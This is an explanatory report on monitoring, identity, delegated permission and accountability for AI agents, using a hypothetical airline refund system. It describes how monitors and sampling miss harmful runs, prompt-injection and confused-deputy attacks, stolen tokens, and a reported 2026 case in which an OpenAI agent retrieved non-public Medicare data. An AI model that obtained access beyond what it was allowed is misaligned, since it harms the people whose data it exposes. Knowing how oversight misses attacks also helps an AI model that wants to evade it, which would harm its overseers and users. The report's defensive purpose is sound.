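where *p* is the share of all runs that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In this example it is 0.24%, or about one flagged run in 419. A reviewer who has dismissed 400 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one too, so the airline would probably catch fewer than 70.

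The airline's runs will differ from AgentDojo's, so these figures only illustrate how scale affects monitoring. When harm is rare, even a much lower false-alarm rate leaves many false alarms to review. For half of the flagged runs to be harmful, the rate would have to fall to 0.07%. The airline would need about 4,300 harmless test runs with no false alarms to show a rate that low at 95% confidence.

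### Narrower rules, sampling and model reviewers

A narrower rule uses more of the run's history. For example, it might flag an unapproved payment only if the recipient doesn't appear in the customer's earlier transactions. On the GPT-4o banking runs, Kekatos and colleagues found that this lowered the false-alarm rate from 44.0% to 24.0% and the detection rate from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients lowered false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The banking false-alarm rates come from only 25 benign runs, so 24.0% is six runs. Across all the models, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs and 37 in 1,376 office runs. They could not add any, because they flag only runs that the general rules also flag.

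Risk-based sampling ranks the runs and sends only the most suspicious to a person. The top 10% of runs ranked by Advani's classifier contained 72% of the false successes, but half of that 10% were false alarms. The top 5% contained 51% of the false successes. But the airline might have only a few harmful runs to train such a classifier on.

Reviewers also need a random sample of the runs that no rule or classifier flagged, since otherwise they would never discover what those methods miss. A small sample isn't enough. If the general rules miss 30 harmful runs among about 70,700 unflagged ones, a random sample of 300 has only a 12% chance of including at least one of them.

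Sampling can also discard important traces before anyone reads them. To save storage, many systems keep only some traces, and they choose which ones when a run starts. OpenTelemetry recommends making the operation, provider, model and server address available for that decision, but none of these indicates that the agent will later refund $780. Deciding after the run is safer because the trace then includes the refund.

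A language model can do the first review. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that uses rules to select risky actions, then has Claude Sonnet 5.5 examine each one together with the preceding trace. The system flags a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. Another model call uses earlier mistakes to improve the rules and the reviewer's instructions.

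One evaluation used replayed runs of workplace tasks by four older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. When the monitoring model reviewed every action in 149 test runs, the system caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. When rules selected which actions the model reviewed, the system caught 72.8% of unsafe runs and flagged 5.9% of safe ones, using 69% fewer tokens.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks. The system flagged four of 68 safe runs (5.9%) on the test set, but eight of 33 (24.2%) on a separate validation set. Zhang and colleagues also left out runs where the benchmark's two sets of labels disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. The reviewing model's provider sometimes refused to process malicious traces, and the researchers counted these refusals as flags.

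Some of the misses came from gaps in the traces. The gate skipped two harmful browser clicks because the benchmark had recorded only each page element's number, so the rules couldn't tell what the agent had clicked.

The table applies these rates to the airline's 100,000 runs, with five minutes for each flagged run. The rates come from different tasks and kinds of harm, so the table can't show which method is best.

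| Method | Harmful runs flagged | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | 70 | 29,300 | 2,450 |
| Narrower payment rule | 70 | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Top 10% by classifier | 72 | 9,900 | 830 |
| Rules, then a model (test set) | 73 | 5,900 | 500 |
| Rules, then a model (validation set) | 78 | 24,200 | 2,020 |

Model reviewers can save more time if they cite their evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests eight recent models as reviewers. Under one of its measures, a model scores a hit only if it identifies at least one exact piece of the reference evidence. The airline could also require its reviewer to name the spans that support each verdict. An employee could then check two or three spans instead of the whole conversation.

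### Automatic suspension

Reading a trace the next morning can't prevent a payment made overnight, so the system built by Zhang and colleagues acts without waiting for a person. It reviews selected actions before they run. If it flags an agent, it blocks the action, stops the agent and writes an incident report. In two simulated multi-agent systems, it flagged every attack in the replayed traces. The evidence so far comes only from replays and simulations, so it is unknown how the system would affect real customers.

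On AgentDojo, the general rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. Software that checks calls only after they run would therefore be too late to stop at least 17.7% of these attacks.

False alarms are also more harmful when they stop a run. At the 5.9% rate, automatic suspension would interrupt about 5,900 harmless runs in 100,000, leaving some customers without their booking or their refund. The airline could instead pause only the suspicious payment, save a checkpoint and ask an employee, but it would need enough employees on duty to answer.

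### Full logs and privacy

A more detailed trace is easier for a reviewer to check, but it also reveals more about customers. A conversation about a refund might include a name, a home address and mention of a relative's death, yet the reviewer may need it to confirm that the customer agreed to a cancellation.

Greptime describes three options for handling message content in OpenTelemetry's conventions. The default is not to record it. A developer can also put the messages in the spans, where anyone with access to the traces can read them. The third option is to store the messages elsewhere, with separate access rules and deletion dates, and put only a reference in the span. The conventions recommend this for sensitive data or large volumes.

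Storing the messages separately limits who can read them, but the airline still has to decide what to keep and for how long. It can check many rules without keeping the text. It could record the refund amount, the booking price and a code in place of the customer's name, and software could compare the two amounts without access to the conversation. This works less well for problems nobody anticipated, such as an agent that pressures grieving customers to accept vouchers.

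The airline could keep full conversations for, say, a month, and then delete those that neither a rule nor a reviewer had flagged. But if a customer complained after three months, her conversation might be gone. Laws may also require the airline to keep some records or delete others.

If the traces are reviewed by a model running on another company's servers, that company also receives the customer data in every trace reviewed. The airline can remove names and card numbers first, but if it removes too much, the reviewer will have little to judge.

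### What companies report about monitoring agents

In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, founder of the AI governance company Roval, says many businesses can't say how many agents they have. Some agents are side projects that developers forgot to switch off when they moved to another job. Individual departments set up others, and software suppliers build more into their products, often turning them on by default. An agent nobody knows about may leave no trace that the company's monitoring system can read. Baum recommends a central inventory that lists each agent's owner, its permissions and the systems it can reach.

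Even the agents that companies know about can be hard to compare. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* notes that some frameworks have built-in tracing while others rely on separate tools. According to Greptime, in May 2026 the tracing software for OpenAI's Python library was the most mature, and versions for LangGraph and CrewAI were still in progress. Datadog mentions a conference talk by one of its employees about the gap between what the conventions specify and what practitioners see in their traces.

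Most of these accounts come from companies that sell monitoring products and benefit when customers worry about gaps. The accounts describe plausible problems but don't measure how often monitoring catches a harmful run or how many false alarms employees review.

OpenTelemetry also warns that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A renamed attribute could create the same ambiguity for an airline, because an alert that matches the old name would stop firing. The airline can test for this by regularly sending the monitoring system a simulated run that breaks Rule 1. If no alert appears, the monitoring has failed.

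## Agent identity and delegated permission

An ordinary trace records which agent paid a refund, but not what right it had to pay it. Before the payment service moves $420, it needs to establish four separate things. Identification establishes which agent is making the request, authentication verifies that agent's identity, authorisation determines what it may do, and delegation determines on whose behalf it acts. Similarly, a woman who shows her passport at a bank has proved who she is, but she still needs her aunt's permission to withdraw money from her aunt's account.

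### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

The quickest way to connect an agent is often to give it an existing login, such as a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that inherits a service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority and supplier bank details it changed during a data "fix". The agent has no named sponsor, and its chat logs, prompts and tool records, even together, don't clearly show what happened.

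The agent could instead use a person's login. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log may then show which employee's account opened a record, but not whether the employee or the agent did.

| Question | Shared service account | Person's login | Agent's own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is it? | any program that uses the account | looks like the person | refund agent, conversation 9020 |
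| Can it prove it? | only that it has the password | only that it has the password | yes, with its own private key |
| What may it do? | whatever any of those programs needs | whatever the person may do | refund this booking |
| For whom? | no record | the person, even if she never asked | customer 5512 |

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. It also warns against permanent keys and bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. One remedy is for the agent's software to sign each request with a private key, so that someone who copies a token from a log can't use it. This doesn't help against prompt injection, because the software also signs a hijacked agent's requests.

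### From the customer to the payment service

A customer can grant only the rights she has. She may cancel her own booking but can't move money out of the airline's account, so a refund needs two grants. Hers covers RES123, and the airline's lets its refund agent pay refunds under the three rules. An authorisation server, a program that issues credentials, can combine the two grants. It gives each agent a token, a short signed record of what the holder may do.

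The credentials might look like this, leaving out the cancellation agent, which would receive a similar one:

| Holder | Permission | Accepted by | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | manage all her bookings | the airline's website | her login session |
| Triage agent | request further tokens for RES123 | the authorisation server | 30 minutes |
| Refund agent | look up RES123 and request a refund of up to $420 | the airline's own tools | 5 minutes |
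| Refund tool | pay $420 to the original card, once | the payment service | 1 minute |

At the handoff, the refund agent's software sends the triage agent's token to the authorisation server, along with proof of its own identity. The server checks that the customer owns RES123 and that this agent handles refunds, and issues a narrower token. The payment service has to check only this new token's signature, expiry and amount.

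*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, makes this narrowing a requirement. If *P*ᵢ is the set of permissions after *i* steps of delegation, then

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *P*ₙ

so no agent can pass on more than it received. The proposal also recommends time limits and allows a cap on the length of the chain.

Under this rule, if all authority passes through the triage agent, that agent must hold the refund permission to pass it on, even though it reads the most untrusted text and never pays refunds itself. The setup in the table avoids this problem by making the triage agent's token valid only at the authorisation server. Someone who tricks the agent might still get it to request a refund for RES123, but couldn't use its token to pay one.

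Short token lifetimes also cause problems when a task pauses for approval. If an employee approves the $780 refund for RES456 the next morning, every token from the previous evening has expired. Permission must then be checked again, which is useful, but the customer may be asleep. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CIBA, a standard that lets a program send the approval request to another device, such as the customer's phone. The server could also keep her original grant for a day and issue new tokens from it. Either way, the tokens should not be stored in the checkpoint, because anyone with access to the saved state could copy them. A vault can hold them and give the agent only a reference.

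### OAuth and MCP

The OAuth 2.0 standard lets a person connect, for example, a scheduling app to her calendar without giving the app her password. She logs in with the calendar provider and approves a list of permissions, and the app receives a token. *AI Identity* argues that this design assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program calls one service. Agents often act hours after the user consents and call one service after another. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend either to let the agent replay the user's token or to give it a broad, permanent key.

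Token exchange fixes part of this. A program trades one token for another that names both the user and the agent acting for her. The refund agent's token might contain:

```
subject    customer 5512
actor      refund agent (earlier actor: triage agent)
audience   the airline's refund tool
scope      refund RES123, up to $420
expires    14:08
```

If the agent had replayed the customer's own token, there would be no actor line. OAuth's token-exchange standard allows a token to list earlier actors but requires services to consider only the current actor when deciding access. The list therefore helps a reviewer reconstruct the delegation chain afterwards, but it doesn't keep an unsuitable agent out of that chain.

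The scope line is also more detailed than in most OAuth systems, where a scope might be just "refunds". NIST mentions an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can express details such as the booking and the amount. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry this context along a chain of calls so that permissions narrow along the way.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) examined MCP when it offered only optional access controls. Later versions added authorisation rules based on OAuth, which are also optional. A server that follows them must accept only tokens issued for it and must not forward a client's token to another service. Otherwise, a dishonest seat-map server could use the token it received to request refunds. The rules protect the connection between client and server, but the airline still has to decide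 which refunds each token allows.

Narrow permissions can mean more requests for approval. NIST warns of consent fatigue, where people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. A customer will probably read one request to cancel RES123 and return $420 to her card more carefully than four technical ones. The server can then derive the narrower tokens without asking her again.

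### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access and uses it for someone who has none. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to the directory that held its company's billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

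Suppose a stranger logs in to his own airline account and asks to cancel RES123, which is someone else's booking. The cancellation agent, which can access every booking, confirms that nobody has flown and cancels it. The refund agent then returns $420, the price in the record, to the original card. All three of the airline's rules have been followed and each agent has proved its identity, but the real customer has lost her seat and finds out only at the airport.

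The agents had permission to cancel RES123, but the stranger didn't. What an agent may do for someone is the overlap of two sets:

allowed = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

With a shared service account, the reservation system can identify the agent but not the user it is acting for. With the delegated tokens described above, the authorisation server would refuse the stranger's request, because his login gives him no rights over booking RES123. Telling the agent in its prompt to check who owns the booking is a weaker safeguard, because the stranger could claim that his wife had asked him to cancel it.

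According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST recommends combining delegation, least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), policies kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. Together, these controls require ordinary code outside the model to calculate the overlap between the user's permissions and the agent's for each request. AWS notes that the problem of excessive permissions carries over from older software, and that agents' speed and scale make it more dangerous.

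The overlap doesn't stop every attack. Suppose the real customer asks the agent to read a hotel's message, and the message contains an injected instruction to cancel her flight. Both she and the agent have permission to cancel it. The token prevents the attacker from reaching anybody else's booking, but she could still lose her own. Preventing that would require her explicit confirmation or a provenance rule like those in FORGE.

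### Identifying an agent to another company

The airline's authorisation server can identify its own three agents, but the bank's agent may never have encountered them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. The ID contains a unique identifier and attributes, such as the company running the system, its safety certifications and past incidents. A single ID for the refund agent would be too coarse, because an attacker might have hijacked one conversation while hundreds of others ran normally. If an instance starts others, links between their IDs could help an investigator trace a large campaign back to its origin.

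The bank can rely on an ID only if it was not altered in transit, was issued by its claimed author, and belongs to the instance presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures can protect against alteration and forgery. A fraudster could still copy the airline's genuine ID and attach it to his own agent, so the ID must also be cryptographically tied to the agent's messages. Even then, the bank must decide whether to trust the airline's description of its agent.

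*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process IDs in an operating system, which let an administrator restrict one program while the others keep running. If one conversation produces suspicious requests, the bank could likewise block it and continue to serve the airline's other customers.

South and colleagues propose a way for the bank to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permission. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets limits and an expiry date. The bank could also see these limits, which it couldn't if they were only written in the agent's prompt.

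In a medical example from South and colleagues, a text-only agent uses a doctor's login on a telemedicine portal. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in the patient's file, but the agent can't process a specialist's video assessment. The agent adds a standard warning that it didn't use all the information, the doctor overlooks it, and the recommendation is incomplete. If the credential had included this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review. South and colleagues also want people to write permissions in ordinary language and have software turn them into access rules. This could introduce the same translation errors that occur with written policies.

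A signed A2A agent card shows who published it, but it describes the bank's agent in general, so it can't be used to tell a hijacked conversation from a normal one. It also doesn't authorise the bank to discuss a customer's disputes with the airline. That would require a token like those described above.

*AgentDID* (2026) goes further than a self-written card by having an outside issuer check claims about an agent and sign the ones it confirms. A sample credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of general agent skills, including 0.75 for a shopping task. An independent score is better evidence than a company's own description, but it is little help in judging how the agent handles disputed charges.

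### Signed mandates for payments

A customer who wants her own agent to buy a flight could paste her card number into its context and tell it to respect a budget. South and colleagues object that this relies on the model to behave as expected and resist attacks. They propose that she instead authorise the agent at particular booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit.

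Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records a customer's permission for an agent to make purchases in cryptographically signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, she approves a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a destination and a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

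A mandate can serve as both permission for the purchase and evidence in a later dispute, but it proves only what the user signed. A mandate for "a flight to London under $500" could also cover a ticket to London, Ontario. The user's signature can't authorise refunds from the airline, because the airline pays for them.

### Registries, owners and revocation

Someone at the airline must decide which agents receive credentials and when to withdraw them. ABT Labs recommends a registry that lists each agent's owner and permissions, as inventories usually do, along with an accountable executive, a risk tier and a status (active, suspended or decommissioned). Agents that are not in the registry get no credentials.

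This makes an inventory much harder to ignore. If credentials expire every few months and only the named owner can renew them, an agent whose owner has left will eventually stop working, and somebody will notice. But an agent that uses an employee's password or an old permanent key can keep working without being in the registry, so the airline would have to replace those credentials as well.

Many services check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. Suppose a thief uses a token that allows refunds on any booking to pay out $420 every ten seconds. If the token expires an hour after the airline revokes it, he can make 360 more payments, worth $151,200. If it expires after five minutes, he can make 30, worth $12,600. A token that allows only a single refund of RES123 would limit the loss to $420, however long it remained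 valid.

Services can close this gap by checking every request with the authorisation server, but then refunds stop whenever the server is down. *OpenID Connect for Agents* also requires services to validate the whole delegation chain. Without this check, revoking the triage agent's token might leave the refund agent's token working. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the authorisation-software company Permit.io, highlights the advisory's related warning that attackers can exploit outdated permissions if a system checks permissions only when an agent starts.

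### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how organisations should identify agents, issue and revoke their keys, limit their access, and handle actions agents take "on behalf of" a person. The paper received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles in October.

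Biometric Update summarises the principles. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The agent should also leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example implementations, but in mid-November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, was still asking for comments on the project's scope. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now have to use in place of "AI".)

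Chains of agents remain one of the main gaps. According to WorkOS, the February paper leaves open what happens when one agent starts another that calls a third, which is close to the airline's design. WorkOS sells identity software, so it benefits if customers think the problem is difficult. However, the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, also told NIST that the identity infrastructure that agents depend on is still maturing.

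### Behaviour, privacy and unregistered agents

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without evidence of safe behaviour, and proposes requiring a safety certificate for sensitive work. A refund agent with perfect credentials can still misread the refund policy, but a certificate would have the same limits as the tests behind it. Identity may be more useful for collecting evidence after deployment, because it lets the airline connect complaints and violations to a particular version of an agent.

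Privacy is a harder problem. If a customer's agent shows the same ID to an airline, a bank and a pharmacy, the three companies could combine their records about her. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Using a different ID for each service would prevent much of this tracking, but it would make it harder to discover that one agent had caused trouble at all three. Chan and colleagues suggest hiding some attributes from some parties, for example by disclosing the user's identity only to government authorities. They concede that whoever receives this information can pass it on.

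Mandatory IDs could also exclude people who run a model on their own computers and have no company to vouch for it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments, mainly for consequential actions such as financial transactions. They suggest that services could limit the number of requests from agents without IDs but should still allow them access.

Some agents will stay outside any registry. The airline can require IDs from its own agents and those of its business partners, but a customer can give her password to an agent that the airline then can't distinguish from her. NIST says that companies may struggle to tell such agents from people, and that work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage. It expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy. Until then, the airline probably has to treat every login as a possible agent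 and ask the customer to confirm on her phone before each consequential step, such as changing the card that receives a refund.

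## Who is accountable for what an agent does

Credentials can show that an airline's refund agent sent a payment and had permission to send it. But if the airline owed a customer $780 and she received $7.80, someone still has to explain and correct the mistake.

Accountability consists of an identifiable party, a duty on that party to explain its conduct, a body that can question and judge the explanation, and consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it similarly in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. A refund agent can generate an explanation, but fines or dismissal can't affect it as they would a person or a company. The accountable party therefore has to be a person or an organisation.

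Causal attribution is narrower than accountability, because it only identifies what led to the outcome. A storm can cause a cancelled flight without being accountable for it. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. An airline can settle a claim without explaining anything, and a minister may have to explain a failure to parliament even if no court would hold her liable.

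Transparency only makes information available. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), wants AI providers to add clear disclaimers to the financial advice their models generate. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on such advice. A disclaimer could inform the other 60%, but it wouldn't give them any recourse.

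### Finding the agent and the step

Recall the cancellation agent that left a $280 refund out of its handoff, so the refund agent paid it again. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error in such a run as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. The decisive error is the pair (*i*, *t*) with the smallest *t* for which

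*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

A complete handoff would have prevented the overpayment, so the cancellation agent is at fault under the definition. The refund agent could also have prevented it by looking up earlier refunds, but its step came later. Under the "earliest" rule, only one agent is at fault for each failure, even when either of two agents could have prevented it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They tested three ways for a language model to identify the agent and step. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names both. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops when it detects a mistake. In the third, it chooses which half of the log contains the error and repeats this with that half until one step remains. For a log of 64 steps,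 the first method takes one model call, the second takes up to 64, and the third takes six.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, but only 14.2% for identifying the step that caused it. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, but reading step by step was better for finding the step.

Finding the step that contains the error is hard because a model must make several correct judgments in a row. If it checks the steps in order and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, it has only a 38% chance of getting through 19 correct steps to reach an error at the twentieth (0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.377). If it instead repeatedly halves the sequence, one wrong choice discards the half that contains the error. A model that chooses the correct half 80% of the time makes six correct choices in a row only 26% of the time.

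RAFFLES, a later system by Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025), has one model propose a fault and others criticise its reasoning over several rounds. On the same data, it identified both the right agent and the right step in over 43% of logs from automatically generated systems and over 20% of logs from hand-built ones. This is a large improvement, but the system is still far too unreliable to decide who should be liable for a mistake, though newer models may do better.

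Even perfect attribution would identify only an agent, because the log doesn't include the people who wrote its tools, chose its model or decided not to test it.

### Dividing responsibility for one refund

The customer who received $7.80 was owed a refund of $780. An employee had to approve it because it was above $500, and the approval screen showed the correct amount. But the refund agent passed the number 780 to the payment company's tool, which expects cents.

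| Party | What it controlled | When it would bear much of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | how well the model follows tool descriptions | the description asked for cents, and the provider knew the model often ignored units |
| Framework author | how the call travels from model to tool | the framework dropped the unit from the description or altered the amount |
| Tool provider | the description, the schema and the tool's own checks | the description never mentioned cents |
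| Airline (deployer) | the choice of parts, the tests and the limits | it never made a test payment or compared receipts with bookings |
| Employee | whether the refund could go ahead | she knew that the tool would pay $7.80 and approved it anyway |

Several rows can apply at once. If the description never mentioned cents and the airline never made a test payment, either company could have prevented the mistake on its own.

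The customer bought her ticket from the airline, so she can demand the remaining $772.20 from it without working out each party's share of the responsibility. The airline can then try to recover its costs from its suppliers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal took this approach to a chatbot that had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

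The main objection to holding the deployer accountable first is that the deployer may have to pay for faults it couldn't have found. An airline can test a payment tool, but it can't inspect the training of another company's model. Its contracts may also cap what it can recover from suppliers, and open-source licences usually disclaim liability. A large airline can negotiate better terms or absorb the loss, while a small travel agency may be able to do neither. Still, it seems fairer for the deployer to bear this risk than the customer, who chose none of the suppliers and can't see the contracts.

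The customer may also use her own agent. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that Meta's Muse, which launched in the UK in November 2026, can chase refunds. If such an agent claimed a refund the customer had never asked for, the airline would have a reason to blame the agent's provider, which the table omits.

### Whether an approval settles responsibility

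An airline might argue that the employee who approved the refund is responsible for it because she had the authority to refuse. This argument is strong if she saw the relevant facts, had time to consider them and could have refused without being punished for slowing down the queue.

In the $7.80 case, the approver accepted the right amount, but the tool paid a different one. Blaming her would make no sense, because nothing on her screen was wrong.

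Accountability is harder to settle when the screen does show the mistake and the employee misses it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also fell, from 82% to 46%. All of them were trained to judge the images, yet seeing the evidence did not reliably protect them from a wrong suggestion.

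People may also have too little time to review what they approve. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had selected the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine procedures. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a signature in such a process is very weak evidence that the individual claim should have been rejected.

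The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. If an airline gives an employee 400 refunds to approve in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each. If checking one properly takes three minutes, the workload the airline set makes it impossible for her to check most of them properly.

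Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The figure doesn't show whether those people review the agents' output carefully or approve it with a quick click.

An airline can test whether its employees catch mistakes in refunds by adding some refunds with known mistakes to the queue, with payment switched off. If employees approve most of them, their approval is poor evidence that a refund is right, and whoever designed the process should keep most of the responsibility for the real mistakes.

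### Whom the current rules bind

The EU's AI Act separates providers, which develop an AI system or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, which use one. For high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers must manage risks, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

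The airline's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so most of these duties wouldn't apply to it even then. But an airline that builds its own agent on another company's model may be both the provider and the deployer of the resulting system.

Illinois's law on outside audits applies to large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It could cover the developer of the airline's model, but not the airline or its payment tool. Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI instead addresses organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to divide responsibilities clearly, decide which actions need human approval, and check whether that oversight works. The framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

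The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, supplements binding rules with examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and its work with firms. It contains 20 case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The guidance applies to regulated firms that develop, buy or use AI, including AI inside another company's product. These firms are already responsible for their systems' outputs and outcomes. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), reads this as a consistent message that firms can't outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors.

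Some of the FCA's examples concern firms that deployed AI before working out who was in charge of it. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that when risks emerged, these firms had no clear route for raising problems or challenging decisions, and that adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their models day to day and who has ultimate accountability. These can be different people. For example, a team leader might review the refund agent's work each morning, while a senior manager answers to the regulator for the decision to use it.

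In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider if its agent offers regulated services. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's agent, and what liabilities they would take on.

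For regulated firms, this system has all four parts of accountability. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their areas, even when a third party supplies the agent, and the firm must be able to show the FCA that it understands its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists possible sanctions including fines, public censure, prosecution and bans on individuals doing regulated work. An airline's refund desk would usually fall outside this system, although its payment company may fall inside it. A financial regulator could therefore get involved if a bank's agent made the same mistake with cents, while the airline might face only a complaint.

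The FCA also says firms must include significant AI failures and near-misses in their reporting of major incidents. In a near-miss, an agent might try to pay thousands of customers a hundredth of what they are owed, but someone stops it before any customer loses money. Because no one lost money, other firms using the same payment tool might never learn of the fault without a report.

### What developers disclose

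Outsiders often have little information they can use to question a company about its agent. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined public information about 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it.

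The index shows what an airline choosing among these agents can learn without asking. It doesn't measure how much testing takes place, because a developer may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing. Unlike a passenger, an airline with a large contract to offer can demand the test results.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending retrieved non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

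| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem and takes the portal offline |
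| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
| 23 November | The government releases the documents |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

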